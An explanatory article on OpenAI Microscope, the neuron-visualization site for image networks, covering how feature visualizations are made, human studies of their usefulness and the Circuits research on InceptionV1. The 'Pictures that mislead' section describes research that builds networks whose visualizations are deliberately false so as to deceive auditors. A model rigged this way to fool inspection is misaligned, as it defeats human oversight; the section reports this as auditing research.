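# OpenAI Microscope: the 2020 collection of neuron visualizations and its part in the Circuits research

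## What was OpenAI Microscope, and what did it contain?

OpenAI Microscope was a public website with pictures of what individual neurons respond to in a small set of well-known image-recognition networks. OpenAI opened it in April 2020 and added a newer kind of network in March 2021. Every neuron had its own page and web link, so someone who read that a neuron detects car wheels could open its page and judge the claim from the pictures.

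### Neurons, layers and activations

A picture enters an image network as a grid of numbers and goes through a series of layers, each of them a set of neurons. In a convolutional network, the kind that Microscope covered, a neuron takes the numbers from one small patch of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. Usually a negative total then becomes zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and when it is high, researchers say that the neuron fires strongly. The same weights apply at every position in the image, so a wheel detector works on a wheel in any corner, and its output for one picture is a whole grid of activations. The interactive tool in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), a forerunner of Microscope, displayed such grids live from a webcam, with 13 by 13 values for each neuron in the fifth convolutional layer. (Usage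 varies. Many papers write "channel" for the detector as a whole and keep "neuron" for the detector at a single position. Microscope's own word was "unit".)

Neurons in later layers respond to more complex things. An appendix to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) has pictures for the neurons of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network also called InceptionV1. The pictures for layer 3a show textures. Those for layer 3b show more complex textures that are still very local, and by layer 4a recognizable things such as bookshelves appear. The final layer outputs the network's answer, typically one number for each class of object.

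Training adjusts a network's weights until it classifies its training pictures well. This gives its makers a working classifier but no account of what any neuron in it does. People often complain that such a network is a "black box", a complaint that OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* took up. The most direct way to understand the network is to look at its neurons one at a time, provided that single neurons mean something. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether they do. They thought the question mattered because, if every neuron was meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse-engineering a network completely.

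Some researchers preferred to study neurons in groups. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) summarized work at Google that treated neurons firing together at the same place in an image as the key to understanding a network. OpenAI's 2019 activation atlases mapped combinations of neurons across hundreds of thousands of examples. Microscope instead gave each neuron its own address, though it was not yet settled that single neurons were the right unit to study.

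### The launch and its aims

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, lists Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter as main contributors and Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah as further contributors. A month earlier, the same six had published the first article of the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill aimed at reverse-engineering InceptionV1. They built Microscope as much for their own research as for other people's.

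Microscope used existing kinds of pictures and existing software. The 2015 webcam tool already showed synthetic images of what a neuron responds to beside the nine training-image patches that made it fire most, and the 2017 appendix let readers click through GoogLeNet neuron by neuron. Lucid, an open-source library, generated all of Microscope's visualizations. It came from Google, although KDnuggets presented it as a new OpenAI release. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* introduced Lucid as an outgrowth of the company's work on DeepDream, the 2015 program that made networks "hallucinate" dogs and eyes into photographs. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Lucid's repository to January 2018. OpenAI's researchers helped maintain it. Once a user has installed Lucid and loaded a network, a single line of code draws the picture for a neuron.

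OpenAI's first reason for building a website was speed. Anyone could make these pictures, but each took a while, and OpenAI said Microscope cut the wait from minutes to seconds, which is easy to believe. The team credited this speed with the discovery of features that they had not expected, such as high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. A two-minute wait matters little to someone who already knows which neuron to look at, but at that rate, looking through a layer of 300 neurons would take ten hours.

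OpenAI wanted the links to let other people check a claim about a neuron immediately, and to make clear which neuron in which network the claim was about. The announcement includes a joke about the five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation. If two teams train the same design separately, neuron 373 in one copy will generally be unrelated to neuron 373 in the other, so researchers could argue for some time before noticing that they were looking at different networks.

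Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, needs little computing power by the standards of machine learning, but systematically visualizing every neuron in a network can still take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor (GPU). OpenAI had paid for those hours, and it also hoped that sharing the results would keep the field open to people who couldn't afford them.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI wrote on the Microscope site that the collection's main value was as "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over the long term, and that it hoped neuroscientists, too, would find the networks easier to approach.

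### "Model organisms" and the choice of networks

OpenAI intended Microscope to cover in detail a few networks that interpretability researchers already studied often. It borrowed the idea from biology, where a species that many laboratories study is called a model organism. Biologists learned much of what they know about heredity from the fruit fly because thousands of laboratories worked on it and could build on one another's results.

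Effort was part of the reason. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) quoted OpenAI as saying on the site that even these few models had hundreds of thousands of neurons in total and many quirks, and that making everything run smoothly was harder than one would expect. InfoQ took the figure to apply to each model, which cannot be right. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), a survey, lists ResNet50 as having 50 layers of 64 to 2,048 neurons, which gives at most about 100,000 neurons. InceptionV1 has about 10,000.

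The analogy is limited because findings about fruit flies often apply to other animals through shared ancestry, while networks that different teams train from scratch have no common ancestor. A finding about InceptionV1 carries over only if other networks happen to learn similar neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that other networks do seem to learn them. Researchers had long known that the first layers of such networks resemble one another, but the team was surprised to see the same families of neurons recur in later layers. This is encouraging, though it was the working impression of people who had also built Microscope.

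OpenAI gave two figures for the number of networks in Microscope at launch. Its announcement begins with eight models but later describes an initial release of nine. The text on the site was also inconsistent. Downes, in *OpenAI Microscope*, quoted its first line with "eight important vision models", while the passage quoted in The Next Web has nine. VentureBeat reported nine and InfoQ eight. Eight seems more likely, because The Next Web's writer, who had browsed the pictures, wrote eight in the same article that quotes OpenAI's nine. The confusion may have arisen because one design could appear twice, trained on different pictures, but OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy.

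Launch-week reports name four of the networks. CLIP joined them the following year.

| Network | Training pictures | Why it was of interest |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, with over 50,000 citations by 2020 |
| AlexNet (Places) | Places, a collection of photographs of scenes | Same design as AlexNet, different pictures |
| InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) | ImageNet | Winner of the 2014 contest and main subject of the Circuits thread |
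| ResNet v2 | ImageNet | Revised form of a later contest winner |
| CLIP RN50x4 (added March 2021) | Images from the internet with their accompanying text | Learned from text as well as pictures |

ImageNet is a labelled collection of photographs. These networks learned from a part of it with over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and InceptionV1's top five guesses include the right class 89.5% of the time, according to *Summit* (2019), a paper on another visualization tool. The contest-winning designs grew quickly, from 8 layers in AlexNet to 22 in GoogLeNet and 152 in ResNet, according to lecture slides by Krishna (2025). Places consists of scenes, not objects, and its Places365 edition has about 1.8 million images in 365 categories. The site had AlexNet trained on each collection, so a visitor could see how different training images affect the neurons in the same design. The Next Web's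 writer thought the Places version looked like Paris.

Unlike the other networks, OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with text, so it has a vision side and a language side. In March 2021, alongside its article *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI put every neuron of one version, RN50x4 (a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold), on Microscope. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Petrov and Goh with the difficult job of porting Microscope to a different backend for this. Microscope also included neurons from other CLIP models. A diagram in the paper shows selected neurons from the final layer of four models, each linked to its Microscope page, but OpenAI promised full coverage only for RN50x4. Goh and his co-authors had trouble getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they could not identify.

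### From network to neuron page

Visitors to the site chose a "location" (where to point the microscope) and a "technique" (which lens to use). The locations formed a hierarchy. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) quoted the help text, which describes a model as a graph of nodes (its layers) connected by edges. Each layer contains operations, or "ops", and each op contains hundreds of units.

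In KDnuggets' example, a visitor picked AlexNet and saw a diagram of its architecture, with images for each layer. Clicking on a layer, such as conv5_1 (one of the fifth group of convolutional layers), brought up a picture for each of its units, and the visitor could then open the material about a particular unit. Some techniques worked only at certain levels. Feature visualization, for instance, applied to a unit but not to the node containing it.

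A neuron's page could include a feature visualization, an artificial image optimized to make that neuron fire as strongly as possible. It could also include dataset examples, pieces of real training images that activated the trained neuron most. The neuron may have learned its pattern from other images, so KDnuggets went too far in describing the dataset examples as the training images relevant to a feature's formation.

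Synthetic tuning curves came from neuroscience, where an experimenter might show an animal bars at different angles and record how strongly a cell responds to each. On Microscope, the curves plotted a neuron's activation against a family of artificial test patterns. Of the three, only the tuning curves show how the response rises and falls as a single property of the image changes, while the other two show only what excites the neuron most.

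The site also had DeepDream images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend the DeepDream method for getting a sense of a layer as a whole, so these images represent layers rather than single neurons.

Microscope offered different material for CLIP than for the older networks. InfoQ listed feature visualizations, dataset examples and response plots for each of the original models. For CLIP, OpenAI announced feature visualizations and dataset examples but no tuning curves. It also added text feature visualizations, which are strings of words that correspond as closely as possible to a given neuron. The older networks could not have these because finding them requires a network that processes text.

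### Reading a neuron's address

OpenAI's announcement illustrates the use of the links with a claim a researcher might make, that InceptionV1 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). Each address has a network, a layer and a number.

The layer names come from the design of InceptionV1, which consists largely of "inception modules", blocks of convolutional layers that run in parallel. *Summit* explains that the last layer of each module is named with the word "mixed", a number and a letter. There are nine: mixed3a and 3b, mixed4a to 4e, and mixed5a and 5b. Researchers often drop the "mixed", as Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) note in *Activation Atlas*, so 4b:373 is neuron 373 in layer mixed4b. The neuron's number is only an index and does not indicate its importance.

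The order of the layers does show that the claim about the car detector is possible, though. Layer 4b comes immediately before 4c, so a neuron in 4c can take the outputs of 4b's wheel and window detectors as its inputs. If the addresses were reversed, the claim would make no sense, because activations in these networks flow in only one direction. Readers can follow the links to all three pages and check whether 373 responds to wheels, 237 to windows and 447 to cars. To find out whether the car detector is built from the other two, they would need the weights between the neurons, which the pictures don't show.

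Lucid uses almost the same notation. In the KDnuggets example, the neuron to be drawn is written as "mixed4a_pre_relu:476", where "pre_relu" means that the activation is read before negative values become zero. A reader could therefore take the address from a Microscope page into a notebook and make new pictures of the neuron.

OpenAI encouraged people to reuse the site's contents, and VentureBeat reported that the images were available through Lucid under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others republish them. Lucid's code is licensed separately under Apache 2.0, which also lets others modify and redistribute it.

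## How were the pictures made, and how far can they be trusted?

Lucid made Microscope's feature visualizations with the method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described in *Feature Visualization*. The computer keeps the trained network's weights fixed and adjusts a picture until one chosen neuron fires strongly. This is roughly the reverse of training, in which the computer adjusts the weights and the pictures stay the same.

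### Following the gradient

The picture starts as random noise. The computer runs it through the network, reads off the neuron's activation and calculates, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers together are the gradient. The computer then changes each pixel in proportion to its number and begins again with the new picture:

new picture = old picture + step size × gradient

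Suppose a neuron takes two pixels, a and b, as input and outputs 3a − b. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 2 (white), and the picture starts mid-grey, with both pixels at 1, which gives an activation of 3 − 1 = 2. The gradient is (3, −1), because each unit of brightness in a adds 3 to the activation and each unit in b subtracts 1. With a step size of 0.1, a goes up by 0.3 and b goes down by 0.1, so the new picture is (1.3, 0.9) and the activation is 3.9 − 0.9 = 3. Another step gives (1.6, 0.8) and an activation of 4. Further steps bring both pixels to their limits at (2, 0), and this picture, white beside black with an activation of 6, is the neuron's feature visualization.

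In a real network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the computer has to recalculate it at every step. The activation also has many peaks, and the starting noise partly determines which one the picture ends up on. For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert maximized a neuron's whole grid of activations together, so a picture scores higher if the pattern appears everywhere. This is probably why so many feature visualizations repeat the same pattern across the whole image.

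### Keeping out the noise

On its own, this procedure raises the activation but fills the picture with fine, meaningless speckle. The speckle seems to be related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip or merge positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but does not fully explain it.

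One remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural pictures. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a thesis on medical image analysis, gives the usual form of the objective:

find the picture that maximizes (activation − penalty)

The penalty might be the total difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which is small in a smooth picture and large in a speckled one. In the toy case, a step from (1.3, 0.9) would then lead to (1.5, 0.9) instead of (1.6, 0.8). The activation would reach only 3.6 instead of 4, but the two pixels would be closer in brightness. Such a penalty also discourages real edges, and the toy neuron responds to an edge between bright and dark.

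The settings published in 2017 include no penalty of this kind. They use two other methods, and the simpler one is to keep moving the picture. Before every step, the computer randomly shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Speckle excites a neuron only if each dot is in the right place, so a small shift ruins the effect, but a wheel is still recognizable after moving a few pixels. Over 2,560 steps, the patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes build up.

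The other technique has the computer adjust the strength of wave patterns instead of the brightness of each pixel. Any picture is a sum of such patterns, from broad ones that span the whole image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. They are scaled so that each step changes the broad waves a lot and the fine ones only a little. Olah and his colleagues also corrected for the way the colours in photographs vary together. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently points toward it, so this is gentler than a penalty. They could not tell whether the technique only produced the same picture faster or led to a different one.

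OpenAI gave no settings for Microscope's pictures in its announcement, so the exact numbers may have differed. Nobody could read the pictures without these techniques, but because of them each picture reflects its makers' idea of what an image should look like as well as the neuron.

### What photographs add

To find dataset examples, the computer runs every image in a collection through the network, records how strongly the neuron fires and sorts the images by that number, so no optimization is needed. For an experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues cropped each of 50,000 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, averaged the neuron's activation over all positions and took images from the two ends of the ranking. For Microscope's cropped examples, OpenAI presumably looked for the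 spot in each photograph where the neuron fired most.

The two kinds of picture make up for each other's weaknesses. In Carloni's example, if the photographs that excite a neuron most all show a cat and a basketball, they don't show which one it responds to. Optimization can separate the two, because a basketball appears in the synthetic picture only if it raises the activation. Carloni used this to look for unwanted associations in Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. The synthetic pictures for "hammer" and "screw" contained fingers and hands, and those for "llama" and "zebra" contained fences, as in zoo photographs. The network had apparently learned to use the fence as evidence for the animal, though Carloni cautions that such pictures cannot prove what a neuron has learned. The method worked less well on medical images, where a network's pictures could become harder to interpret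 as its accuracy rose.

Photographs from the dataset show what makes a neuron fire in practice. The synthetic picture for neuron 4a:143 in InceptionV1 looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur. The photographs broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

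Neither kind of picture shows what makes a neuron fire moderately. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 for car wheels and 7 for clock faces. Its synthetic picture will show a wheel, and so may its top nine photographs out of more than a million, so a visitor will conclude that it detects wheels. But later layers also receive the activations of 7, and clocks may be far more common than perfect wheels. Borowski and colleagues mention this criticism, using a hypothetical feature that reaches only 70% of the maximum activation. *Feature Visualization* points out that researchers with a dataset can look further down the ranking, but a visitor can't do that from a page of top examples.

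Cost was one obstacle to checking the whole range, since human raters learn little about any given neuron from most images. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) presents a way of choosing images for raters that reduced the labelling needed about thirtyfold. Together with other savings, this cut the estimated cost of a large comparison of explanations for vision neurons from $108,000 to $720.

### Tests with people

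Borowski and colleagues measured whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do, since a picture can look convincing without being useful. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly excite a neuron, and the other showed nine that excite it least. These images were all synthetic in one condition and all photographs in another. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from the top of the neuron's ranking and one from the bottom, and the participant had to choose the one from the top. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

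In the first experiment, ten people who knew about such networks judged 45 neurons of InceptionV1. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and with no examples they did little better than chance. When they answered correctly, they were 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The team had included the photographs as a baseline and had not expected them to work better than the synthetic images.

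A second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, on 80 neurons. Participants again scored higher with photographs (91%) than with visualizations (72%). When they saw only one strongly exciting image, the scores were 73% and about 65%. The experts did no better than the laypeople. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers had chosen a neuron for its clear pictures or at random, which somewhat eases the concern that published visualizations are unrepresentative.

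Borowski and colleagues made their own synthetic images with Lucid, using its copy of InceptionV1 and the 2017 settings, and took photographs from a part of ImageNet that the network had not trained on. None of the images came from Microscope, which they cite only as an example of an interactive tool and on the question of whether different networks learn similar features. Their results probably apply fairly well to Microscope's InceptionV1 pages, since Microscope used the same library and network for those. However, those pages showed synthetic images and photographs side by side, a combination that the experiments did not test.

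A test about photographs may unfairly favor photographs over synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks behave on natural images. That seems right to me as a description of the field's aims, but synthetic pictures are still useful for separating what causes a neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside it.

The more serious problem is that participants can pass the test by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test on two other networks but replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, apparently because they could use the least exciting images to rule out an answer. Elimination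 may therefore account for part of the 82% and the 92%. But it cannot easily explain why participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images, because they also did so when they saw a single exciting image and had nothing to rule out.

Later tests made it harder to answer by elimination. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 174 people saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which would excite the neuron more. Both the kind of visualization they saw and the network significantly affected how often they were right. Colin and colleagues dropped the two choices and tested features from six newer networks, where each feature was a combination of neurons extracted by a second model. Participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs and maps of where the feature fired, then either clicked where they expected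 it to fire in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis included 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the networks' median clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86. People described the features of the lowest-scoring network, DINOv2, with the most confidence, so feeling sure of what a neuron picture shows may not be a reliable sign of being right.

The 2017 method also works poorly on newer networks. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used it to draw pictures of the classes that such networks recognize, then gave each picture back to the network it came from. ResNet50 assigned only 21% of its pictures to the right class. Their own method, which makes a picture's activations in earlier layers resemble those of real images, reached 99.9%, and 58 participants found its pictures easier to understand than those of competing methods. But for a neuron inside the network,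 VITAL imitates the photographs that activate the neuron most, so its pictures could again include things that merely accompany the feature, although the method has a step to filter these out.

### Pictures that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose feature visualizations were false. They added a small detector to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because the optimization starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. They then added a neuron that copies a feather neuron when the input is a photograph and a doughnut neuron when it is synthetic. In ordinary use the new neuron responds to feathers, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. They could do this to the whole final layer, and could even make neurons' visualizations show the Mona Lisa, while the network's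 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick, which needed no detector, relied on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a neuron far more than any photograph does. The researchers added components to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the activation goes beyond the natural range. All 512 neurons in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed that visualizations can be manipulated even without altering a network's architecture, and proposed a defence.

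These results matter most to an auditor inspecting a network from a company that wants to hide something. Nobody has suggested that the well-known networks on Microscope were rigged. But the tricks work because a network can process synthetic images differently from photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary InceptionV1 does this too.

For each class, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that the synthetic picture and photographs produced in every layer. They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic pictures scored around 0, so in those layers the picture for "cat" resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualizations do not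 explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is broader than the test, which covered only the final layer, where the right answer is known. The Circuits researchers worked mostly on neurons in earlier layers. A picture for an early neuron passes through few layers, so it has less opportunity to activate the neuron in a way that natural images don't. Still, neurons in the middle layers supposedly respond to parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should activate the same ones as a photograph of a cat.

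Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could learn from a neuron's most and least exciting pictures if the method worked perfectly. For the toy neuron, 3a − b, the most exciting picture is (2, 0), with an activation of 6, and the least exciting is (0, 2), with −2. A different neuron, 4 + a − 3b, has the same two pictures and the same two activations, but for an all-white picture, (2, 2), the first neuron outputs 4 and the second outputs 0. The midpoint of the range is 2, so someone who has only the two pictures and their activations cannot tell whether white is closer to the top or the bottom of the neuron's range.

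The team proved a general version of this. For any rule that predicts a neuron's activations from the two pictures, some possible neuron has the same pictures but at least one activation that the rule gets wrong by half the range or more. Always guessing the midpoint is never off by more than half the range. The result holds for neural networks in general, and doing better requires strong additional knowledge about the neuron. However, the result only concerns what can be guaranteed. Participants in Borowski's first experiment had little more than such pictures to go on and were right 82% of the time about an actual network, though only for extreme photographs.

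Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the pictures for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses. They advise combining the pictures with other evidence, such as dataset examples, though these can also be manipulated.

### A picture as a variable name

In 2020, the Circuits researchers compared a feature visualization to a variable name in a computer program. Small pictures, such as one of a curve, are easier to remember than hundreds of neuron numbers, but the researchers did not intend them to capture everything that the neurons do. *Feature Visualization* had already acknowledged that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself.

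This is a good answer to the complaint that the pictures leave things out, but a weaker one to the concern that they may mislead. A wrong name can be worse than a number, because a programmer who sees a variable called "total" may never check whether it holds an average.

Besides looking at pictures, the Circuits researchers studied the weights connecting a neuron to the layers before and after it, much as a programmer reads the code around a variable to find out what it does. For curve detectors, they assembled seven separate arguments that the neurons do detect curves. But they spent only a few minutes on many other neurons, so the labels on those are much less reliable.

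## How did Microscope serve the Circuits research?

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread on 10 March 2020, five weeks before OpenAI released Microscope to the public on 14 April. The article already described high-low frequency detectors, and in the launch announcement OpenAI credited their discovery to quick browsing of neurons. The team must therefore have had a fast way to browse neurons before Microscope's public release. Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata had built the project's internal tools, and the first three became Microscope's main contributors.

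Olah had already noticed by mid-2018 that curve-detecting neurons form a family, so the public website played no part in finding the Circuits thread's best-known example. The site mainly helped readers, who could now look at the neurons the articles described.

In a saved copy of *Zoom In*, pictures of curve detectors link to Microscope pages, such as the one for 3b:379, while circuit diagrams link to a separate "weight explorer". A reader who wanted to check a whole circuit therefore needed both tools. Olah and colleagues may have added the Microscope links after publication, since the site was not yet public in March.

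### Three claims about networks

The plan, on the thread's home page at Distill, was to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and try to understand each one and its connections. The network seemed small enough for a group to attempt this. *Zoom In* gave three claims that would make the effort worthwhile if they were true:

1. Features are the basic units of a network, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
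2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The team called this universality.

Olah and colleagues described the claims as deliberately speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

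Microscope was most useful for the first claim because visitors could use the pictures on a neuron's page to judge whether the neuron responds to one recognizable thing. However, a feature in that claim is a "direction", meaning any weighted combination of neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times one neuron's activation plus 0.6 times another's. Microscope had pages only for single neurons, which are the simplest case.

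Microscope showed the neurons at each end of a circuit's connections but not the connections themselves. The team wrote in June 2020 that the site would soon show weights too, but the additions OpenAI announced for CLIP the following March did not include them. The site helped with the study of universality by putting several networks in one place, although visitors still had to find the matching neurons.

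Microscope was a tool for understanding neurons. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah described this as the first step of reverse-engineering, followed by understanding the weights between neurons. The order matters because a weight of 0.7 between neuron 373 and neuron 447 means nothing to someone who does not know what either neuron detects.

The talk's example is neuron 4b:409. Its top photographs show dogs' heads, but the same might be true of a neuron that detects snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The neuron's feature visualization makes these alternatives less likely because it shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head.

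### The car detector and its parts

The announcement gives the example of a car detector (4c:447), a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). Readers could use the three neurons' Microscope pages to confirm these labels, but not the connections between the neurons. A neuron that responded to shiny paint and bumpers would have much the same top photographs as one that used wheels and windows, because real cars have all four. Even a feature visualization that clearly showed wheels would not show which neurons in the previous layer had detected them.

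An earlier neuron connects to a later one through a grid of weights, one for each position in the patch from which the later neuron takes its input. The earlier neuron excites the later one at positions where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. From these weights, Olah and colleagues found that the car detector responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom.

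With invented numbers, and only two positions in the patch, the weights might be:

| | Window detector | Wheel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

For an upright car, suppose the window detector fires at 5 at the top and the wheel detector at 4 at the bottom. The total is 5 + 4 = 9, so the car detector fires. If the car is upside down, the total is −4 − 5 = −9, which becomes zero, so the detector doesn't fire. The weights in this toy example therefore describe a rule, "windows above wheels", that nobody could confirm from pictures of the three neurons.

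The diagram in the saved copy of *Zoom In* also links to a third neuron in the earlier layer, 4b:491, which the announcement leaves out. A real neuron has far more inputs than the diagram shows, and researchers usually look only at the largest weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that they did not know how much of the explanation lay in the many small weights.

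They also turned the car detector's weights into pictures. At each position in the patch, they took the weights from all the earlier neurons together and generated an image that excites that combination. The resulting grid has window-like images above wheel-like ones. It is a useful overview, but it can fail where a single position responds to several very different things.

A claim about weights is also easier to test, because it predicts what will happen when someone changes them. One circuit in *Zoom In* has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and right. The pathways run in parallel through three layers and inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah reported that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is stronger evidence than any neuron page could provide.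 The network was public, so readers could attempt the same edit, but only in code.

### Fifteen neurons that nobody expected

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) wrote in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that the team found fifteen high-low frequency detectors in layer 3a while systematically characterizing the early layers. This differs slightly from OpenAI's announcement, but the two accounts are compatible. Researchers would not search for a kind of neuron they had not thought of, so to find one they need to look quickly at many neurons.

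These neurons respond to a contrast between fine detail and smoothness, which often comes from a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the metal lattice of a microphone. They also fire at changes of texture within one object, such as where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, so they don't respond only to the edges of objects.

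Schubert and colleagues tested this reading with artificial patterns, varying both their angle and the difference in fineness between the two sides. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

The pictures did not show how the network produces such a neuron. It could combine earlier neurons that already respond to a contrast at a particular angle, or it could place neurons that detect fine texture at any angle beside others that detect smooth texture. Schubert and colleagues found the second arrangement in the weights. The strongest inputs to every detector came from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine texture and one for smooth. Where one group excited a detector, the other inhibited it, and only the layout differed from one detector to the next.

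They then looked at how the next layer uses these neurons. Of the 20 neurons in 3b with the strongest connections to the family, eight help detect boundaries. A boundary detector typically responds the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense because an object can be on either side of a boundary.

This last step also showed that weights can mislead. To study neurons two layers apart, researchers often multiply the weights along each route and add the results, ignoring that the network sets negative totals to zero. Suppose a fine-texture neuron excites one high-low detector from the left (+1) and inhibits its mirror image from the left (−1), and both detectors excite a boundary neuron equally. The sum is 1 − 1 = 0, even though fine texture strongly influences the boundary neuron in a way that depends on the rest of the image. Voss and colleagues describe this problem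 with a boundary detector, 3b:345.

### Sorting the first 1,056 neurons

Soon after *Zoom In*, the team published a catalogue of all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, sorted into families. The catalogue began because Olah wanted to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. Olah, who drafted it, said the work would have been impossible without infrastructure from others, especially Schubert and Petrov.

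A family is a group of neurons that detect variations of the same thing, often a dozen copies at different angles or in different colours. The team sorted neurons by their feature visualizations, their dataset examples, how the previous layer produces them and how the next layer uses them. Microscope showed the first two. For the other two, the article let readers click on a neuron to see the 50 neurons in each neighbouring layer with the strongest connections to it. The article included this feature partly so that anyone who suspected cherry-picking could look at more than the published diagrams.

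Some families of neurons can be understood only by looking at their weights. The "black and white" detectors in layer 3a respond when colour is absent. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so the detectors fire when none of those neurons do. A visitor with only the pictures would see many grey images and might guess that the neurons detect fog or old photographs.

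The catalogue also showed why the team preferred to sort neurons by hand. Net Dissect, an automatic method, labels a neuron by the category of image region that best matches its activations. It matched neuron 372 in layer 3b with cats, but from the pictures the neuron appears to detect whiskers pointing left. The label misses what the neuron does this early in the network, though it isn't exactly wrong.

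The team acknowledged that the families were ad hoc. They suspected that some were real groupings and others were only convenient. Many neurons in layer 3b fitted no family because they were too complex to describe simply but not yet specific to an object. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. This estimate is the team's own judgement, and no outside test supports it.

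### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The team chose curve detectors for its most thorough study because they lie between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and detectors for things like ears or cars, which many researchers doubted. The study focused on ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

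| Argument | What the team found | Could a Microscope page show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualization | Images optimized to excite the neurons reliably contain curves | Yes |
| 2. Dataset examples | Photographs that excite a neuron strongly have curves at the expected angle; those that excite it moderately have less perfect ones | Only for the strongest photographs |
| 3. Synthetic examples | The neurons respond to drawn curves near the right angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | Partly, through tuning curves |
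| 4. Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next in the family starts | No, this takes a comparison across neurons |
| 5. Implementation | The weights from earlier layers form a recognizable method for detecting curves | No, this takes weights |
| 6. Use | Later neurons for circles, spirals and 3D curvature use the curve detectors as expected | No, this takes weights |
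| 7. Handwritten circuit | Curve detectors with weights that the team set by hand behave much like the originals | No, this takes a new network |

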